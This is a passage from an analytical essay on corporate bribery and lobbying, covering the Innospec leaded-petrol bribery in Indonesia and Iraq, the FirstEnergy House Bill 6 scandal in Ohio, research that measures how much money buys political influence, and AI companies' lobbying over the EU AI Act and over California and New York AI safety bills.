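In Iraq, Innospec tried to keep out a rival additive, MMT, which contains manganese instead of lead. Its maker, Ethyl Corporation, had introduced leaded petrol in the 1920s. Iraq's oil ministry planned a field trial of MMT in 2006. Jennings later admitted conspiring to bribe officials so that the trial would go badly, according to *Innospec Ltd* (2012), a statement by the Serious Fraud Office, the British agency that prosecuted him.

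Innospec gave its agent in Iraq, Ousama Naaman, about $150,000 for this. Naaman sent back the ministry's report and boasted that MMT had failed "against all odds", so anyone who read the company's files would have concluded that the bribe had worked. But when he pleaded guilty, he agreed in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of the Offense* (2010) that he had kept the money, though he did bribe Iraqi officials on other occasions.

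### What the judges decided

Innospec pleaded guilty in Britain and the United States in March 2010. Lord Justice Thomas, who sentenced the company in Britain, found that a major part of the bribery's purpose was "to delay the phasing out" of lead in Indonesia. Prosecutors had agreed that the penalties might exceed $400 million in the United States and $150 million in Britain, according to FCPA Professor's *Lord Justice Thomas's Innospec Sentencing Remarks* (2010). Because the company could not pay that much and stay in business, prosecutors settled for $40.2 million in all, including $12.7 million for Britain. Thomas called the British fine "wholly inadequate" but imposed it.

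The SEC calculated that Innospec made $60 million in profit from contracts it won with bribes in Indonesia and Iraq, so the penalties took back only about two-thirds of the profit. Innospec had also spent more than $32 million on investigating itself and cooperating with the authorities. The penalties and these expenses together exceeded the profit, but a manager in 2002 who thought the chance of discovery was as high as one in two would still have expected the bribery to be profitable.

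British courts also convicted four executives. Dennis Kerrison, chief executive until 2005, got four years in prison, which the Court of Appeal reduced to three. Jennings got two years, the regional sales director Miltiades Papachristos got 18 months, and David Turner, who ran the lead business and testified for the prosecution, got a suspended sentence. In 2015 an Indonesian court sentenced Suroso Atmomartoyo, a former Pertamina director, to five years for taking $190,000, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *Innospec Ltd*. The owner of the agency got three years.

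### What an extra year cost

No court put a value on the harm. The following estimate gives an idea of the scale, but it could easily be several times too high or too low.

According to the SEC, Innospec owed the oil official a bonus of $261,055 for 2000. If he earned $50 on every tonne, Indonesia bought about 5,200 tonnes of tetraethyl lead that year, which contained about 3,300 tonnes of lead. American cars burned about six million tonnes of lead over the decades, so McFarland and colleagues' estimate of 824 million lost IQ points works out to about 137 points per tonne. At the same rate, one year of leaded petrol in Indonesia would have caused a loss of about 450,000 points. If an Indonesian child's future earnings were then worth $20,000 in today's terms, and each lost point lowers them by 1%, the total loss comes to about $90 million.

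That estimate is probably too low, because Indonesian cars burned leaded petrol in very crowded cities. A high estimate counts children instead of tonnes of lead. About two million children were born in Indonesian towns each year. If leaded petrol lowered each child's IQ by the American average of two and a half points over a childhood, each year of use caused a loss of five million IQ points, worth $1 billion.

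| One year of leaded petrol in Indonesia | Rough value |
|---|---|
| Bribes (the SEC's total, spread over six years) | $0.5 million |
| Innospec's profit (5,200 tonnes at the 2005 margin) | $22 million |
| Children's lost earnings | $90 million to $1 billion |
| Extra subsidy needed to go fully unleaded | $420–530 million |

Even the low estimate of the harm is about 180 times the bribes and four times the company's profit. The last row comes from Pertamina's marketing director, who said in May 2005 that the switch would need another four to five trillion rupiah in subsidies (The Jakarta Post's *Pertamina runs out of gas in unleaded fuel campaign* (2005) misprints this as dollars). The estimate of harm leaves out heart disease, which made up about three-quarters of the benefits in the American study of 1985, so the switch was probably worth the money. But an honest finance official could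 still have hesitated over the bill. The bribes may have been so small partly because Innospec was paying officials to put off something the government could hardly afford.

### How long was the delay?

Judge Goymer, who sentenced the four executives in 2014, called the delay "a direct consequence of the actions of the company", according to *Supersize me* (2014), a post on Barry Vitou and Richard Kovalevsky's law blog. The Serious Fraud Office's *Two More Guilty in Innospec Conspiracy Trial* (2014) also claims that the conspirators "significantly" extended the sale of leaded fuel. Neither source gives the length of the delay.

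Part of the reason is that prosecutors did not need one. A company is guilty of bribery if it pays an official corruptly, whether or not the official does anything in return. Kerrison's lawyers argued that the corruption largely reflected Indonesia's inability to upgrade its refineries. The Court of Appeal replied that whether the country could afford the upgrade was "essentially irrelevant". That makes sense when deciding a prison sentence for bribery, but it doesn't help answer the fourth of the four questions, which asks what would have happened without the bribes.

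Indonesia missed its 2003 deadline for ending the use of leaded petrol, planned to switch in January 2005, and had gone fully unleaded by 2006, according to The LEAD Group (2011), which campaigns against lead poisoning. The delay was therefore about three years, and Innospec can't have caused all of it. Goymer accepted that the transition could not have happened overnight, though he said the company used this as an excuse. Pertamina also blamed problems with operations and procurement. Some of the bribes had little to do with the phase-out. The agent asked for money to pay off a rival who was marketing Chinese lead. That payment would have protected Innospec's market share without keeping Indonesia on leaded petrol any longer.

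It is fairly clear that the government had ordered the phase-out, the company paid to obstruct it, and at least one official took the money. Several years of payments to the people who bought the fuel additive probably made some difference, but the delay they caused could have been anything from a few months to most of the three years. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

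### Sixty million dollars for House Bill 6

A subsidiary of FirstEnergy, an electricity company based in Akron, Ohio, owned two ageing nuclear plants on Lake Erie, Davis-Besse and Perry. The plants were struggling to compete with cheap natural gas. In 2017 FirstEnergy asked the state legislature for subsidies, but the bills to provide them stalled. The company then began to support Larry Householder, a Republican legislator who wanted to become speaker of the Ohio House of Representatives.

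Over about three years FirstEnergy and its subsidiary sent roughly $60 million to Householder's network, most of it through Generation Now, a non-profit that did not have to name its donors. The money helped elect his allies in 2018, and their votes helped make him speaker in January 2019. He also spent about half a million dollars of it on himself, including on his debts and a house in Florida. House Bill 6 became law in July 2019. When opponents petitioned for a referendum to repeal it, the network spent heavily to stop them, and they did not collect enough signatures.

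The law added a charge to electricity bills to fund the two nuclear plants. ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026) gives the total as about $1 billion, and Law360's *Ex-FirstEnergy Execs Face New Bribery Charges After Mistrial* gives it as $1.3 billion. FirstEnergy's side stood to gain about 20 times what it spent. A household would have paid up to 85 cents a month for the nuclear plants, so no single customer had much reason to fight the charge, as Olson would have predicted. The law also subsidised two coal plants built in the 1950s, one of them in Indiana. It lowered the share of electricity that utilities had to get from renewable sources from 12.5% to 8.5%, and ended the state's energy efficiency requirements.

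Federal agents arrested Householder in July 2020. A jury convicted him of racketeering conspiracy in March 2023, and he is serving 20 years in prison. Matt Borges, a former chairman of the state Republican Party, got five years for helping to defeat the repeal campaign. FirstEnergy admitted its part in 2021 and paid $230 million under an agreement that let it avoid trial.

Prosecutors have had more trouble convicting the executives. FirstEnergy paid $4.3 million to Sam Randazzo, a lawyer and lobbyist, shortly before the governor made him the state's chief utility regulator in 2019. Randazzo then helped draft House Bill 6. He later died by suicide while facing charges. Ohio prosecutors say the payment was a bribe, and they put the company's former chief executive, Chuck Jones, and its former top lobbyist, Michael Dowling, on trial in Akron. After six weeks of evidence and nine days of deliberation,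 the jury could not agree, and the case ended in a mistrial in March 2026. One difficulty was whether Randazzo counted as a public official when he got the money. A former lieutenant governor also testified that Jones and Dowling were still pushing for someone else to become the regulator. In June a grand jury indicted the two men again on 22 counts. They have asked the judge to acquit them of the original charges.

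### Did the law make climate change worse?

Nuclear plants emit almost no carbon dioxide, so a bribe that keeps one open could reduce the risk of extreme climate change. The Davis-Besse and Perry plants produced about 17 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than all of Ohio's wind and solar power at the time. The renewable and efficiency rules that House Bill 6 cut would have supplied or saved roughly another 12 terawatt-hours a year by 2027. If the plants would otherwise have closed, the law might have lowered emissions on balance, even with its subsidies for coal.

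Both nuclear plants kept running without the law's subsidies, which the legislature repealed in March 2021 before customers had paid them. Higher electricity prices and later a federal tax credit helped, though nobody could have counted on either in 2019. The coal subsidies lasted until 2025. The legislature never restored the renewable and efficiency rules, so the law's most lasting effect was to weaken climate policy.

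The bribes almost certainly bought the nuclear subsidies, but it is less clear that they caused the cuts to the clean energy rules. The evidence on the subsidies is unusually good, because similar bills had failed in Ohio two years earlier, and the main change since then was that FirstEnergy's money had helped to choose the speaker. But Republican legislators had been trying to weaken the clean energy rules for years. They froze the rules for two years in 2014, and in 2016 Governor John Kasich vetoed a bill that would have made them voluntary for two more. The legislators who repealed the subsidies in 2021 could have restored the rules and chose not to. With a governor willing to sign, Republican legislators might well have made the cuts without bribes.

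### How the schemes came to light

The officials responsible for overseeing the companies did not uncover either scheme. The Innospec case began with a United Nations inquiry into corruption in the Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to buy food and medicine. Innospec had paid kickbacks to win contracts under the programme. American investigators followed these up and passed the case to Britain in October 2007, after Indonesia had stopped using leaded petrol. In Ohio, a worker on the repeal campaign told the FBI that Borges had offered him money for inside information, then secretly recorded his conversations with Borges.

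No one can tell from cases that surface this way how common such bribery is. A company can hide $300,000 by raising an agent's commission by a few percentage points and sending a false invoice for the rest. If Innospec had never sold lead to Iraq, its payments in Indonesia would probably have stayed secret, and the missed 2003 deadline would look like an ordinary delay in a poor country with old refineries.

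## What money and connections buy: the measurements, 2003–2026

Courts could establish what FirstEnergy paid for House Bill 6, but most attempts to influence policy are legal, so researchers have to measure their effects statistically. Many start from a question the economist Gordon Tullock asked in 1972: if companies can buy policy, why do they spend so little on it? American campaigns cost about $200 million at the time, while hundreds of billions of dollars in public spending and regulation depended on who won.

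*Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) found that political donations were just as puzzlingly small three decades later, compared with the government spending at stake. In the 2000 elections, defence contractors and their employees gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties, while the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts. Companies could easily have given more, since only 4% of donations from political action committees (PACs), the funds through which companies and unions give to candidates, came near the legal limit of $10,000. Of the 500 largest American companies, 40% had no PAC.

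In 1985, sugar producers gave $192,000 to members of the House of Representatives, which then voted 267 to 146 to keep the sugar subsidy. The economist Thomas Stratmann calculated that without the donations the subsidy would have lost 203 to 210. The subsidy was worth about $1.1 billion a year to the industry, so if he is right, each dollar donated returned more than $25,000 over five years. If legal donations paid that well, it is hard to see why FirstEnergy would have broken the law for a return of about 20 to one, or why any large company would go without a PAC.

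Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that most political donations are not investments. Individuals supplied about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion raised in 2000, at an average of $115 each. They give for much the same reasons that people give to charity. Because candidates can raise money from them, no single company has much leverage. This explains small donations well, but not lobbying. Interest groups spent $3 billion on lobbying in 1997 and 1998, about ten times what their PACs gave to candidates, and few companies can have done so without expecting a return.

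### Votes and share prices

Ansolabehere and colleagues surveyed nearly 40 studies of whether donations change votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the tests, donations had no statistically significant effect or seemed to push votes against the donors' interests. The researchers also ran their own test, using the scores from 0 to 100 that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gave House members between 1978 and 1994. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a change of at most two points, compared with more than 30 points for replacing a Democrat with a Republican. Even the two-point change may not be due to the money, because companies tend to give to members who already agree with them. When the researchers compared each member's scores only with the same member's scores in other years, the effect disappeared.

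A donation might still benefit a company in ways that votes don't show, such as when a politician speaks privately to a regulator. In a 2020 study that they summarised for the Cato Institute, Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch looked for such benefits in share prices. They used very close elections in which a company had given to only one of the two candidates. The winner of such an election is close to random, so if politicians repay their donors, shares in companies that backed narrow winners should rise compared with shares in those that backed narrow losers. Across nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 companies, the two groups' shares did equally well. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* reports a similar result for changes in the law. Rulings that affected hundreds of millions of dollars in corporate giving had no apparent effect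 on the share prices of the companies concerned.

Fowler and his co-authors ruled out an average gain of more than 0.3% of a company's value from one additional friendly official, or $30 million for a company worth $10 billion. A $10,000 PAC donation could return a thousand times its amount to such a company and the gain would still be too small for them to detect. Their result is good evidence that donations rarely produce enormous favours, but it doesn't show whether donating is profitable.

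Some researchers have found larger effects. Akey (2012), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, studied close special elections, which fill seats vacated between regular elections. He put the gap between companies that backed winners and those that backed losers at 1.7% to 6.8% of their value, though special elections are rare, so he had far fewer to study. Do, Lee and Nguyen, in *Political Connections and Firm Value*, studied companies whose directors had social ties to candidates for governor. When the candidate narrowly won, the company's value rose by 3.89%, and the gain was larger in more corrupt states.

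The clearest returns come from Brazil. According to *The Spoils of Victory* (2015), public works companies that gave to winning congressional candidates of the ruling Workers' Party could expect extra government contracts worth at least 14 times their donations. *The Economic Returns of Firms' Political Connections* (Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto, 2026) found that companies connected to the winners of close races for mayor also got more contracts. The connected companies were donors, campaign suppliers, and companies whose owners belonged to a party in the mayor's coalition.

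These findings are compatible with the American ones if influence depends on how much one official can do alone. A mayor can steer a contract to a friend, whereas a member of Congress has one vote among 535. This matters for catastrophic risk because a few people in one agency make many of the important decisions, such as whether to license a reactor or accept a company's safety figures. Innospec, for example, needed to bribe only a handful of officials to keep Indonesia buying lead.

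### Meetings and contacts

Donors may also be paying for access to politicians. This is hard to test by counting meetings, because politicians like to meet their allies and their allies like to donate. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) used an experiment instead. In the summer of 2013, a liberal campaign group asked 191 House members from one party to meet about a dozen of its local supporters, all of them political donors, to discuss a bill to ban a chemical. In its emails, the group told a randomly chosen third of the offices that the supporters were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents.

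About half the offices in each group agreed to some kind of meeting. But the member or the chief of staff took part at eight of the 64 offices that knew about the donations (12.5%), compared with three of the other 127 (2.4%). These numbers are small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, although Kalla and Broockman calculated that a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The email never suggested that the supporters had given to that particular member. A lobbyist who had helped to raise money for the member would presumably get better access.

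Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez ran an experiment on city governments in five states and found no advantage for donors (*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*). But they asked for public records, which officials must provide by law, so the result may not apply to members of Congress, who can refuse almost anyone and have time for very few people.

Nine House members became sponsors of the chemical bill during Kalla and Broockman's study, and the House never voted on it. The proportion who became sponsors was the same whether or not they had heard about the donations, but with so few sponsors, the experiment could not have detected a moderate effect on policy.

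Companies that want meetings can also hire someone who used to work for the politician. Former federal employees brought in 56% of the revenue of American lobbying firms between 1998 and 2008. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2010), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, separated the value of connections from that of expertise by measuring how lobbyists' revenue changed when a senator they had once worked for left office. The departure didn't change what the lobbyists knew, but their revenue fell by 24% on average, or about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. The fall came within six months and lasted. It was large when the senator had sat on one of the committees that control taxes and spending, and there was no measurable fall when the senator had not.

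Roughly a quarter of these lobbyists' revenue therefore depended on one senator staying in office. Clients stopped paying so soon after the senator left that they must have been watching fairly closely. They could still have been mistaken about what they were buying, and some may have paid for years of lobbying that changed nobody's mind.

### What happened to 98 issues

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists, is the largest study of whether lobbying succeeds. They randomly chose 98 issues that Washington lobbyists were working on and followed each for four years. On about 60% of the issues, policy did not change. Differences in money, staff, members and other resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

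Wealthy groups often fail because they are fighting other wealthy groups. A large drug company may face a large insurer, and a poor campaign group may have a rich industry on its side. Baumgartner and his colleagues found a big imbalance in resources on only 19 of the 98 issues. The richer side succeeded on six of the seven issues where it defended the existing policy, and on five of the twelve where it wanted a change. There are few cases, but they suggest that money is better at preventing change than at producing it.

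Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007), in *Does Money Buy Power?*, describe a campaign that failed despite having no opponents. Congress introduced a telephone tax in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War, and a century later it still added 3% to phone bills. Nearly 100 business and consumer groups wanted to abolish it. In May 2000 the House voted for repeal, with only two members against. Senate leaders had other priorities, so supporters attached the repeal to a spending bill, which the president vetoed for unrelated reasons. By the next session the budget surplus was gone, and the repeal had no chance.

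Politicians had much more effect than money. The president's administration was actively pushing for change on twelve of the 98 issues, and seven of those ended in significant change within two years. White House opposition puts an industry at a serious disadvantage, as the CFC producers discovered, while an industry with White House support may have little need for lobbyists.

### What one percentage point is worth

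Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, tried to put a price on influence over legislation. She divided the bills of the 2007–2008 Congress into 538 energy policies, traced each from bill to bill, and found that 45 became law. She then fitted a model to companies' lobbying spending. In the model, each group of companies lobbies for or against a policy based partly on what it expects its rivals to do.

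On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points, partly because opposing lobbies partially offset each other. Even a group with no opponents would have had to spend at least $3 million to change that chance by 1.2 percentage points. Yet the average return on lobbying was between 137% and 152%.

Lobbying can have a small effect and still earn a high return because the stakes are so large. An average policy in Kang's data was worth more than $500 million to the group that lobbied on it, so raising its chances by 1.2 percentage points was worth at least $6 million, twice the $3 million cost. The same holds for the ten firms introduced earlier, which face a safety rule that would cost them $2 billion. If they can lower the rule's chances by one percentage point, they save $20 million in expectation, twice what they would spend on a $10 million lobbying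 budget. The public would lose $100 million in expectation, or 1% of the rule's $10 billion in benefits.

Comparing outcomes directly would probably not reveal such a small effect. Suppose lobbying against a policy lowered its chance of success by one percentage point from Kang's average of 8.4%. A researcher comparing policies that companies had lobbied against with similar policies they had left alone would need about 6,000 of each to have even a 50% chance of distinguishing the effect from luck. Kang had 538 policies in total, so she needed a model, and her results are only as reliable as its assumptions about how companies decide what to spend.

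The effect of lobbying also varies widely around Kang's average. Most of the 538 policies would have died in committee regardless of spending, while Meng and Rode estimated an effect of 13 percentage points for the Waxman–Markey bill, which attracted far more money than an ordinary proposal. Kang's figures still help explain Tullock's puzzle. Companies lobby because the stakes are high, but they spend far less than the policy is worth to them because each additional million has less effect.

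### Does policy follow the rich?

The most famous result in this field comes from polls conducted between 1981 and 2002 on 1,779 proposed policies. Martin Gilens collected the polls and checked whether each policy took effect within four years. In 2014 he and Benjamin Page reported that economic elites and business groups had substantial influence on American policy, while average citizens had "little or no independent influence" (quoted in Pepinsky 2014, *You Don't Come into My Journal, Drop a Causal Inference Challenge*). Journalists took this as proof that the United States was an oligarchy.

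The influence of rich Americans is hard to separate from that of ordinary Americans because the two groups mostly agree. Support for a policy among the affluent correlated at 0.94 with support among people on middle incomes. Bashir (2015) raised this as one of his objections in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*. In his work on income groups, Gilens dealt with the problem by looking only at policies on which two groups differed by more than ten percentage points. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) argues that this step produced the result by causing Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined.

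The table uses invented numbers to show how this can happen.

| Which group likes the policy more | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Share that become law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| The affluent | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| The poor | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| The poor | 70% | 50% | 30% |

Among policies that the affluent like more, an extra 20 points of support from the poor goes with a rise in the chance of becoming law from 30% to 40%. Among policies that the poor like more, it goes with a rise from 20% to 30%. But a researcher who pools all four rows finds that 30% of policies become law whether support among the poor is 30%, 50% or 70%, because the two rows at 50% support have rates of 40% and 20%, which average 30%. The poor then seem to have no influence, while the share that becomes law rises steadily from 20% to 40% as support among the affluent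 increases.

This table could come from a government that ignores the poor and passes laws based only on what the affluent want. It could also come from one that gives both groups equal weight but, for some separate reason, is ten points more likely to pass a policy that the affluent like more. Enns accepts that Gilens's data can't establish which group has more influence, but he argues that they do show that policy tends to follow the preferences of the public as a whole, even after allowing for the positions of business and other organised groups.

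On his blog, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) asked Enns whether this changes much, since proposals still have a better chance when the affluent like them more than the poor do. Enns replied that it does, because people who believe that politicians ignore them completely have no reason to take part in politics. In an earlier exchange, Gilens (2015) argued in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that ordinary people often get what they want, but only because the affluent happen to want it too. Enns (2015) answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* that if middle-income Americans had got their way as often as the affluent on the disputed policies, only about 20 outcomes would have changed in more than two decades.

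The argument matters less for catastrophic risk than it might seem. The affluent people in Gilens's data were at the 90th percentile of income, a level two married schoolteachers could reach, and were not the owners of oil companies. Pollsters also ask mostly about proposals politicians are already discussing, so the data contain little about laws nobody has proposed.

### Votes, details and agendas

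A vote on a whole bill is probably the hardest thing for a company to change, because it is public, party leaders are counting, and an opponent can use it in an advertisement. Donations seem to matter more when few voters are watching. In the survey by Ansolabehere and colleagues, Stratmann's two studies of votes on agriculture found a significant effect for 21 of 30 measures of donations. Two other studies, of votes on arms control and the MX nuclear missile, found a significant effect for only 2 of 21. Other researchers found weaker effects on farm votes, so the contrast may be partly luck. Some difference is still plausible, since legislators with firm views about nuclear war may have none about milk prices.

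The details of a law get even less attention than a minor vote. Kang's example is a solar energy tax credit that first appeared in a failed energy bill and became law as part of the 2008 bank rescue. Anyone who studied only the vote on the rescue would have missed it. A company that can't stop a safety law may likewise settle for a later deadline or an exemption for existing plants. Access should be most valuable for changing such details, because a company's lawyer can suggest wording to a committee's staff long before any member votes. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices* makes the same point about meetings, which have little value to interest groups except as a way to influence how bills are drafted. However, researchers have measured influence over details much less thoroughly than influence over votes, so this part of the explanation is plausible but not proven.

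Of the 538 policies Kang studied, 387 died before reaching the floor of either chamber. In a summary of her research, Kang (2015) warns that banning lobbying might change policy more than her 0.05 points suggest, because lobbyists may affect which proposals Congress considers. The choice of topics also matters for the 98 issues, which Baumgartner and his colleagues drew from what lobbyists were already working on. Those topics differ a good deal from what the public considers most important.

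The most troubling finding for catastrophic risk is that existing policy has an advantage over proposed changes. Reducing a new danger usually takes a new law, so an industry that opposes the law only has to keep things as they are, and well-funded groups usually succeed at that. The same inertia protects existing safety rules. The Clean Air Act has survived for more than fifty years, even though many of the companies it regulates would have preferred a weaker law.

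### Corruption and disaster across countries

None of these studies can be used to estimate how many people die because of corruption. In 2011 the engineer Nicholas Ambraseys and the geophysicist Roger Bilham tried to do this for earthquakes, which kill mainly by bringing down buildings. If an inspector takes a bribe to overlook weak concrete, the consequences may not appear for decades. Ambraseys and Bilham compared countries' scores on an index of perceived corruption with their incomes, since poor countries tend to be more corrupt. Over three decades, 83% of the deaths from buildings collapsing in earthquakes were in countries more corrupt than their incomes would predict.

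Marina Povitkina made a similar comparison for carbon dioxide in 2018, using data on 144 countries from 1970 to 2011. More democratic countries had lower emissions, but only where corruption was low. One possible reason is that voters can demand a climate policy but can't make bribed officials enforce it.

Such correlations are weaker evidence than the experiments and the studies of close elections. A few earthquakes account for most of the deaths, so the 83% depends heavily on where those earthquakes struck. The corruption index began only in 1995, and a disaster may lead people to rate their government as more corrupt. Corrupt countries also tend to have too few engineers, weak courts and old buildings, any of which could cause deaths without any bribery. Povitkina's result has the same problem, because a competent civil service would both reduce corruption and make climate policy work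 better.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to other global risks. These comparisons rely mostly on differences between countries as unlike as Denmark and Haiti, but a handful of countries own all the nuclear weapons and do most of the advanced work in biology and AI. Several of them score quite well on corruption indexes. A national average also doesn't show whether a particular regulator is honest.

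### What nobody has measured

Every study described here measures something, such as votes, meetings, share prices or deaths, but some of the most effective influence may leave nothing to measure. In 1971 the political scientist Matthew Crenson compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with filthy air. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary, which depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, did not pass one until 1962. Crenson found little sign that U.S. Steel had lobbied against a law. Local politicians seem to have expected the company to object and avoided the subject. Two cities can't prove much, but a researcher looking only for lobbying in Gary's records would have missed the company's influence.

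Threats can work in the same way. Suppose an industry has $50 million ready to spend against any senator who sponsors a certain bill. If the senators believe the threat, none of them sponsors the bill and the industry keeps its money. Official records will show no spending and no bill, as they would if nobody had thought of the bill. This is another possible answer to Tullock's puzzle, since companies may spend only a small part of what politicians fear they could spend. Kalla and Broockman suggest that legislators may be attentive to donors partly to stop them from giving to an opponent.

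Even ordinary lobbying is partly hidden. American law counts people as lobbyists only if they spend at least 20% of their time on it, so a former senator who makes a few phone calls a week doesn't have to register. Draca, one of the researchers who tracked the Senate aides, has since studied unregistered lobbyists.

Harm is hardest to measure when the disaster has not happened. Ambraseys and Bilham could count deaths because large earthquakes strike somewhere almost every year. Nobody can yet compare deaths from engineered pandemics between countries that make DNA sellers check orders and countries that don't. Researchers can test the safeguards directly, for example by placing disguised orders for dangerous sequences and counting how many sellers fill them. Such tests would show how well protected a country is, but finding out whether lobbying caused a gap would still require evidence about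 how officials made their decisions.

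## Lobbying over AI laws, 2023–2026

Since 2023, legislators in the EU, California, New York and the US Congress have tried to regulate the most capable AI models, and the companies that build those models have lobbied over the rules in all four places. The table shows how much three of these companies reported spending on federal lobbying.

| Federal lobbying ($ million) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
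| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.76 | about 3.0 |
| Anthropic | 0.28 | 0.72 | about 3.1 |
| Meta | 19.3 | 24.4 | 26.3 |

These totals cover every subject a company lobbied on. Meta has also lobbied on privacy, competition and children's safety for years, so nobody can tell from its total how much it spent on AI laws. OpenAI's $3 million is small for a company that investors valued at $500 billion in late 2025, which fits Tullock's puzzle about how little companies spend on politics.

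According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. One of their interviewees said that 77% of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials registered that year were with industry.

### Foundation models in the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by use, with strict rules for "high-risk" uses such as choosing whom to hire. It was unclear how this approach should apply to foundation models, such as the GPT models behind ChatGPT, because they can be put to almost any use. Legislators had to decide whether a model's developer should have duties of its own or whether all the duties should fall on the businesses that used the model.

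In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most powerful models. A month later *Time* published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in 2022, arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. These positions are compatible, since Altman wanted licences only for models above some level of capability. But Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Companies can also leave opposition to their trade associations, which a congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues generally lobby against any rules for general-purpose AI.

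In November 2023, weeks before the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties on foundation models with codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising young developer, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become a shareholder and adviser at Mistral, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company.

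The EU adopted binding duties anyway. Developers must document their models, and those that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations to train one must also test it for large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Companies had pushed for a higher threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then the best-known model, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a threshold ten times higher would probably have exempted every model on the market. Industry had more success with open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Google had asked the EU to exclude open-source software from the law (Yew and Judge, 2025, *Anti-Regulatory AI*), and the final Act exempts much of it.

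In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the European Commission for a two-year pause on the EU's AI Act. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses by up to 16 months. Lobbying was one reason for the proposal, but the technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late, and several governments wanted a delay.

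The proposal kept the duties on the most capable models, which a code of practice spells out. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) complains that successive drafts weakened the code until its human rights protections were optional. The final code still expects developers of the largest models to assess whether those models could help someone make weapons of mass destruction or escape human control.

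### California and New York

California nearly passed a stricter law than Europe's. SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage.

Google, Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress, not the states, should regulate the most capable models. The AI Alliance, a group whose members include Meta and IBM, wanted exceptions for open-source models throughout the bill. Some opponents warned that founders of start-ups could go to prison. The bill at that stage made it perjury to lie to the state in a safety certification, which did not put honest founders at risk of prison. Legislators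 later removed the perjury provision.

Anthropic objected to the bill's new state agency, and it wanted the state to be able to sue only after a disaster or when one was imminent, not because a safety plan looked inadequate. Wiener accepted much of what Anthropic asked for in August 2024. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Elon Musk, who owned a rival laboratory, supported the bill, as did the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Both houses passed the bill by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

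Exactly a year later Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Required | Required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required from 2026 | Not required |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Required | Not required |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the computing cost of training, if there was harm or an imminent threat | $1 million |

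For a model that took $500 million of computing to train, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $50 million in SB 1047 to $1 million in SB 53. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million a year, which take in more than $1 million a day. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI did not, and asked Newsom to treat companies that followed the EU's code of practice as complying with California's rules.

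New York's RAISE Act was also weakened before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to make it more like California's law and to cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. In both states the industry failed to prevent a law but got a milder one, much as Peltzman's model of the vote-seeking politician predicts. A governor might want a milder law even without lobbying, because AI companies employ people and pay taxes in her state.

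### Washington against the states

Many companies also tried to stop the states from regulating AI at all. They wanted preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to approve the ban. Anthropic publicly opposed it.

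The companies reasonably argued that following fifty sets of state rules is expensive, and that a law in California affects a model people use in Ohio. But the House bill contained no national rules to replace the state rules it suspended.

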